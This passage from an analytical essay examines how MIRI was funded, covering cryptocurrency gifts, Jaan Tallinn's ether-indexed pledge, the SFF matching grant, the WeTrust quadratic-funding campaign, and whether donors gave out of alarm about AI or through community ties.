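Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, so the largest gift did not come from cryptocurrency wealth. He had long supported MIRI through Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its grants and the new $10 million total about $26 million, well above the MKR donor's total.

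MIRI has not said how the anonymous donor became rich, so the gift can't count as evidence of whether cryptocurrency money had returned.

MIRI wrote that the fundraiser and the two gifts had "roughly tripled" its reserves. Adding $16.3 million to the $10 million it had expected to hold gives $26.3 million, about 2.6 times as much. That would pay for more than three years at the median budget of $8 million, or about two years and seven months at $10 million, the upper end of MIRI's budget projections. With only the December money, MIRI would have had $13.4 million, enough for about twenty months at the median budget.

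MIRI can now hire with more confidence, but its finances depend on very few people. Moskovitz alone gave enough for fifteen months of spending at the 2026 budget, while the 350 December donors together gave enough for about twelve weeks.

In its latest posts as of early November 2026, MIRI had not announced another fundraiser or published new financial figures. The posts covered calls for an industry slowdown, Chinese statements on AI governance, and AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel MIRI had started. With reserves at this level, MIRI has little need to run a fundraiser in December 2026.

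### Tallinn's ether and the matching grant

Cryptocurrency may have contributed indirectly to the fundraiser through the match. Tallinn told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency and gave coins directly to avoid capital gains tax.

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn pledged that each year from 2020 to 2024 he would give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether. The table shows 2021 to 2024, using figures from *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022) and the matching overviews for 2022 (2023), 2023 (2024) and 2024 (2025).

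| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum he promised | What he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2022 | $994 | $19.9 million | $23 million |
| 2023 | $1,190 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42.0 million | $51 million |

Because Tallinn based his pledge on the year's lowest ether price, he could set aside 20,000 ether in January, sell it on any day that year and raise at least what he had promised. A pledge based on the average price could have left him short if he sold when the price was below average.

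The rule also kept brief booms from raising the pledge. Ether was worth about $4,170 when Buterin gave some to MIRI in May 2021, so 20,000 ether would have sold for $83 million. Tallinn owed $14.4 million for that year because ether had been much cheaper at its low point. In 2022 ether fell to less than a quarter of that May price, but his minimum rose by 38% because the 2022 low was above the 2021 low. The pledge followed the long rise in ether's price, which made it a much steadier source of money than gifts made when prices peak.

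He also gave more than he had to in each of these years, for a total of $140 million against a minimum of $100 million. In his overview of 2021, he mentioned another large charitable project that he would probably count towards later years if the price of ether held, because SFF's process could not handle that much money alone. A moderate fall in the price of ether would therefore not necessarily reduce SFF's grants by the same proportion.

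The pledge ended with 2024, so it did not set the size of the 2025 match. If Tallinn had extended it, his minimum would have fallen to at most about $35 million in 2025, since Hostetler's figures imply that ether traded near $1,756 that April. He had promised at least $10 million for SFF's 2025 round. SFF expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million in that round but recommended $34.3 million.

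Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, a little under 5% of the round. (MIRI's recap gives two totals for the fundraiser, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437, which differ by the $7,000 dropped when this sum is rounded to $1.6 million.) Twelve evaluators in three groups estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator. One group, the Freedom Track, accounted for 97% of MIRI's money. MIRI's own Malo Bourgon and Soares were evaluators that year, but in the Main Track, which accounted for only $46,000. The process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so a large grant doesn't imply that most of the twelve thought highly of MIRI.

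Applicants such as MIRI could choose to take money as a match, which improved their evaluation, and could set the rate anywhere from 25 cents to $4 for each dollar from other donors. MIRI chose a rate of $1 and a year-end deadline. A rate of $4 would have let it claim the money after raising about $400,000 from donors, an amount it had raised before Christmas, but would have given people less reason to keep giving until New Year's Eve.

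SFF had also fixed the match in dollars before the appeal opened, so a fall in ether that December did not reduce what MIRI could claim, even if it made Tallinn poorer. It could, however, reduce the funding available in later rounds. Tallinn is again the funder of the 2026 round, in which SFF expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million. But his statement about his wealth dates from 2020, and he also invests in technology companies, so cryptocurrency may now be a smaller part of his wealth.

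### Little sign of FTX money

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, was a much riskier source of money for charities. Its grantmaking body, the Future Fund, launched in February 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarises a Reuters report that some university researchers never received the money they were promised, while others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

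FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations working on AI, according to *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI* (2022). Anthropic received $500 million of that, leaving the others an average of less than half a million dollars each.

MIRI does not seem to have relied on FTX money. FTX is not among the twelve donors MIRI lists as having given at least $500,000. MIRI's contributions from all sources in 2022 were only $1.6 million, so the Future Fund can't have provided much in its nine months of existence. It may have made a smaller grant, but MIRI ended that year with $23.8 million in net assets and could easily have repaid one.

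## Alarm or community ties

High prices and tax savings help explain when cryptocurrency holders gave and why they gave coins, but both apply equally to any US charity that accepts coins. Two other explanations concern why these donors chose MIRI.

The alarm explanation is that donors gave because they shared MIRI's high estimate of the danger from AI. If so, they would not have given if they had thought the danger was small, even with the same friends. The community explanation is that donors gave because they belonged to, or knew people in, the circles around MIRI, such as LessWrong and the effective altruism movement. If so, they would not have given to MIRI if they had never come across those circles, even if they had been just as worried about AI.

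If alarm drove the gifts, they should have grown as MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic in public, and donors should have preferred MIRI to less alarmed organisations. If community ties drove them, donors should have had links to these circles before they gave, and should also have supported other causes popular there, such as bed nets.

Some donors may have given only because they liked the research. They would probably have given less after MIRI began to keep much of its work private in late 2018, and less again when it scaled the research back.

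### Bitcoin on LessWrong

Some people in the circles around MIRI knew about bitcoin almost from the start. In *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018), Scott Alexander notes that Wei Dai, one of the first people bitcoin's inventor contacted about it, often contributed to LessWrong. So did Hal Finney, the first person other than the inventor to make a bitcoin transaction. The first LessWrong post about bitcoin appeared in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, predicted that the price could someday pass $10,000. The price was about $11,600 when Alexander wrote his post.

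Alexander found from a survey of his blog's readers that 9% had made at least $1,000 from cryptocurrency by December 2017. Among those who had found the blog through LessWrong, 15% had made over $1,000 and 3% over $100,000. He thought this was mediocre for people who had heard about bitcoin so early, and he gave the community a C.

But 3% is a lot for a charity that depends on a few large gifts. If MIRI's 745 contributors in 2017 had resembled the LessWrong readers, about 22 of them would have made more than $100,000. Four gifts made up most of the cryptocurrency MIRI received that year.

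The survey has no comparison group, so it can't show that LessWrong readers did better than, say, other programmers in California. People who had just made money may also have been more willing to answer. Readers who held coins did not necessarily give any to MIRI.

Alexander also noticed that the argument for buying bitcoin resembled an argument for worrying about superintelligent AI. Someone who expected bitcoin to fail could still sensibly spend $10 on it, because the possible gain was so large. Many people on LessWrong similarly reason that even a small chance of making AI safer is worth pursuing, because the far future matters so much. A person who likes such arguments might buy bitcoin early and also take MIRI seriously, without a friend suggesting either. The overlap between bitcoin holders and MIRI's supporters could therefore come partly from a shared way of thinking.

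Alexei Andreev replied to Alexander in February 2018 that the discussion had missed the social side, since LessWrong was a hub for clever contrarians when bitcoin appeared. Andreev has given MIRI $71,763, though MIRI's list of contributors doesn't include the source of the money. Yudkowsky did not regret missing the chance to buy bitcoin early. He had decided that investing was not his job, and that anyone who found an easy profit could take it and donate to MIRI later.

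The same list includes $132,226 from Alameda Research, the cryptocurrency trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried started in Berkeley before FTX. Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, so this is one of the clearer ties to the community. MIRI lists Alameda among donors who gave less than $500 in the five years to April 2026, so nearly all of the money came before FTX launched its Future Fund.

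A month after FTX failed, Alexander gave *The Inevitable Speech About Crypto* at a winter gathering of people from these circles. He thanked Buterin, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb for supporting "our favorite community organizations", and named MIRI first. His thanks show that insiders saw MIRI as part of their community and knew who had paid for it, but not that the three donors saw themselves as members.

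### The WeTrust campaign

A matching campaign in November 2018 gives a rare count of the ether holders MIRI could call on. WeTrust, a San Francisco company that built financial services on Ethereum, offered to match gifts of ether to 18 charities. The Daily Hodl (2018) reported that WeTrust would match donations in full, up to $100,000. Near the end of the campaign, MIRI (2018) instead described a pool of 500 ether, then worth about $53,000, and a formula that gave great weight to the number of donors.

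The formula came from "Liberal Radicalism", a method that Buterin had designed with Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig, two economists. It is now better known as quadratic funding, and this was its first use. In the standard version, if a charity receives gifts of *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, its match is

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)² − (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ).

If the matches add up to more than the pool, each charity's match shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose three charities each raise 16 ether and the pool holds 72 ether.

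| Gifts to the charity | Sum of the square roots | Match by the formula | Match after scaling to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gift of 16 ether | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four gifts of 4 ether | 8 | 48 ether | 12 ether |
| Sixteen gifts of 1 ether | 16 | 240 ether | 60 ether |

If a fifth person gives just 0.1 ether to the charity with four gifts, its match under the formula rises from 48 to about 53 ether. MIRI told supporters that gifts of 0.1 ether, the minimum, would raise the match rate for everyone who gave more. Some supporters put a lot of effort into trying to work out which version of the formula WeTrust was using.

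MIRI came first with 64 donations totalling 147.751 ether, and the Lupus Foundation came second with 22 donations totalling 23.851 ether. MIRI received over 91% of WeTrust's matching money. If WeTrust had divided the same money in proportion to the ether donated, MIRI would have received at most 86%, so the matching formula raised its share by at least five percentage points.

WeTrust does not seem to have paid out the whole pool. A 91% share of 500 ether would have been worth about $48,000, but MIRI reported a total of just over $31,000 for the donations and the match. At about $106 per ether, the price implied by MIRI's figures, the donations were worth $15,700 and the match about the same. WeTrust may have capped each charity's match at 100% of what its donors gave, which would fit the terms The Daily Hodl reported.

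The result suggests that an unusual number of MIRI's supporters held ether and that they would act together at short notice. They were just as quick with dollars that same week, when 11 MIRI donors got $40,072 into a Facebook match before its $7 million pool ran out in the sixteenth second. This fits the community explanation. But a lupus charity has no particular reason to attract ether holders, so beating it proves little. The people who gave to MIRI may also have been very worried about AI.

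The campaign is also weak evidence about the large donors, because its average gift was only 2.3 ether, or about $245. Buterin gave as much in December 2017 as about 3,100 gifts of that size. If the 64 gifts came from different people and counted towards the 2018 fundraiser, about 18% of its donors gave through WeTrust, but their ether and the matching funds made up only 3% of the money raised.

### What donors said and where else they gave

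Christian Calderon and Marius van Voorden do not seem to have explained their gifts publicly. Calderon's single gift doesn't fit either explanation well, since someone with lasting ties to the community or a lasting fear of AI would probably have given again.

McCaleb did give his reasons, in *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters*, a guest post for a later winter fundraiser. He expected human-level AI much sooner than people had imagined, and thought it could transform the world for better or worse. He praised MIRI's work on reliable machines that could learn human values, and valued its independence from the need to make a profit. He did not mention extinction or say how likely he thought a disaster was. By then he was also an adviser to MIRI, so he had ties to it as well as some concern about AI and an interest in the research. His post doesn't show which mattered most. He has since committed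 $1 billion of his cryptocurrency fortune to building artificial general intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the current views of MIRI's leaders.

A small donation can also reach MIRI because the donor knows someone who cares about AI. One person gave $3,000 to charity in December 2018 and wrote that windfall gains from cryptocurrency had helped make it possible. The donor gave $2,000 to GiveWell and let a colleague, who was studying mathematics for AI safety research, direct the other $1,000. The colleague chose to give $500 of it to MIRI.

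The donors' other gifts mostly fit the community explanation better. Both the Canadian investor of 2018 and Buterin gave more to global health than to MIRI. The poker players' 2018 drive began with $940,000 in matching money for eight charities that work on present-day problems. It had $200,000 for MIRI and Raising for Effective Giving, which depended on the support of one player, Aaron Merchak. A donor as alarmed as MIRI's leaders would presumably have divided the money differently.

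But these records are a biased sample. Outsiders know about the Canadian investor's other gift because an effective altruist organisation handled it and wrote about it, and about Buterin's because they were recorded on the public ledger and in the press. A donor so frightened of AI that they gave only to MIRI would have no other gifts to find. The available evidence therefore favours the community explanation more than the full facts might.

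### Gifts that came before the pessimism

The timing seems to count against the alarm explanation. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published his "Death with Dignity" post on LessWrong, in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making superintelligent AI safe. MIRI began moving into public warning the following year. But the eight large cryptocurrency gifts described so far, from McCaleb's XRP to Buterin's ether of 2021, had all arrived before the post. They came to about $24 million, five-sixths of it from the two gifts that MIRI announced in May 2021. MIRI has not announced a large cryptocurrency gift since.

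MIRI's leaders had thought the danger grave long before 2022, so this is not strong evidence against the alarm explanation. Yudkowsky helped found the organisation to build advanced AI as fast as possible, but changed his mind around 2001, when he realised that it might not be safe by default. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep some research private, partly because of this worry. Anyone considering a gift in 2017 or 2021 could easily have learned that MIRI thought humanity's survival was at stake.

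The biggest change in 2022 was that Yudkowsky expressed less hope in public. A donor needs to believe both that the danger is large and that the charity can reduce it, so even a very frightened donor has less reason to fund MIRI's research if its co-founder says it will not succeed in time. In his speech, Alexander stressed that the post told people to keep trying to win, but a donor could still have reasonably concluded that the money would do more good elsewhere. The alarm explanation therefore doesn't clearly predict larger gifts after April 2022.

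Prices and MIRI's own finances also changed. The table sets them beside MIRI's public position and the large cryptocurrency gifts it announced.

| Period | Ether price | MIRI's public position | Fundraiser | Large cryptocurrency gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Boom | Technical research | Yes | $2.4 million |
| 2018 | Falling | Technical research | Yes | $1.0 million |
| 2019–2020 | Mostly low | Research, much of it private | 2019 only | None |
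| Early 2021 | Boom | Research, much of it private | No | $20.0 million |
| 2022–2023 | Mostly low | Deep pessimism, then public warning | No | None |
| 2024 | Higher | Public warning | No | None |
| December 2025 | Down | Public warning | Yes | None |

Since MIRI turned to warning the public about AI, it has not run a fundraiser during a cryptocurrency boom. In an interview in early 2023, Yudkowsky said that he was not quite sure what MIRI would do with another $50 million, and that it was holding its last giant cryptocurrency donation until it found a use that would help. Cryptocurrency holders who were worried about AI and heard this had little reason to donate more.

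The lack of a fundraiser can't fully explain the lack of gifts in 2024, though. MIRI did not run one in 2021 either, and it still received $20 million that May. Someone who grew rich and frightened in 2024 could have sent ether unprompted, as Buterin had done, and MIRI asked for donations in an update late that year, but it received very little. This is only weak evidence against the alarm explanation, because MIRI had also told readers that it had about two years of reserves. Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million in early 2026, soon after MIRI had asked for money to continue its warnings, so the new message did not put off every very rich donor.

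The timing of the MKR gift also weakens the idea that donors gave mainly because they liked the research, since it came when there was much less new research to read. Several donors had complained about the privacy policy, so an interest in published research may explain some gifts, but it is unlikely to explain the largest.

### When people learn the alarm from the community

Even a full record of who gave and when might not show whether donors gave out of alarm or because of community ties, since many people first learned about the danger of AI through the community. Someone might read Yudkowsky on LessWrong, become worried about AI, make a fortune in ether and then give some of it to MIRI. Both explanations would be correct for this donor, who would not have given without the worry or become worried without LessWrong.

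A list of donors could make community membership look like the reason people gave, even if only those who were very worried about AI did so. Suppose that 1,000 people inside the community and 1,000 outside it grow rich from cryptocurrency, and that half of the insiders but only 2% of the outsiders are very worried about AI. If one in ten of the worried people gives to MIRI and nobody else does, MIRI receives 50 gifts from insiders and 2 from outsiders, so 96% of its donors belong to the community.

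Better evidence would come from donors who had either community ties or strong worry, but not both. McCaleb may be close to having ties without much worry, though his post doesn't say how large he thought the risk was. Some of the new donors in December 2025 may have read Yudkowsky and Soares's book but known nobody in MIRI's circles. Such donors would be good evidence that alarm alone can lead people to give, but MIRI has not published how the new donors heard of it or whether any held cryptocurrency.

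Community ties could also affect which charity a worried donor chooses. Many organisations now work on the dangers of AI, and an outsider would struggle to judge whether MIRI's unpublished mathematics was any good. A donor who knew the researchers could rely on their own impression of them, or on a friend's. Such a donor would have given to AI safety out of alarm, but chosen MIRI because of community ties.

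Among the donors with known histories, ties to the community are easier to find than alarm as strong as MIRI's. The MKR donor, who gave 69% of the money from the eight large gifts, is anonymous. MIRI calls this person "a long-time supporter", but has not said what they believe about AI, whether they knew anyone at MIRI or what else they fund. Learning this donor's reasons could change the answer to whether alarm or community ties mattered more.

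Small donors can be anonymous too, and MIRI counts all the anonymous donors to a fundraiser as one person to simplify its records. It had many more anonymous donors in 2019 than in earlier years, and thought new privacy laws might be the reason. MIRI could learn more without naming anyone by asking donors how they first heard of it and how likely they think a catastrophe is, and publishing the totals.
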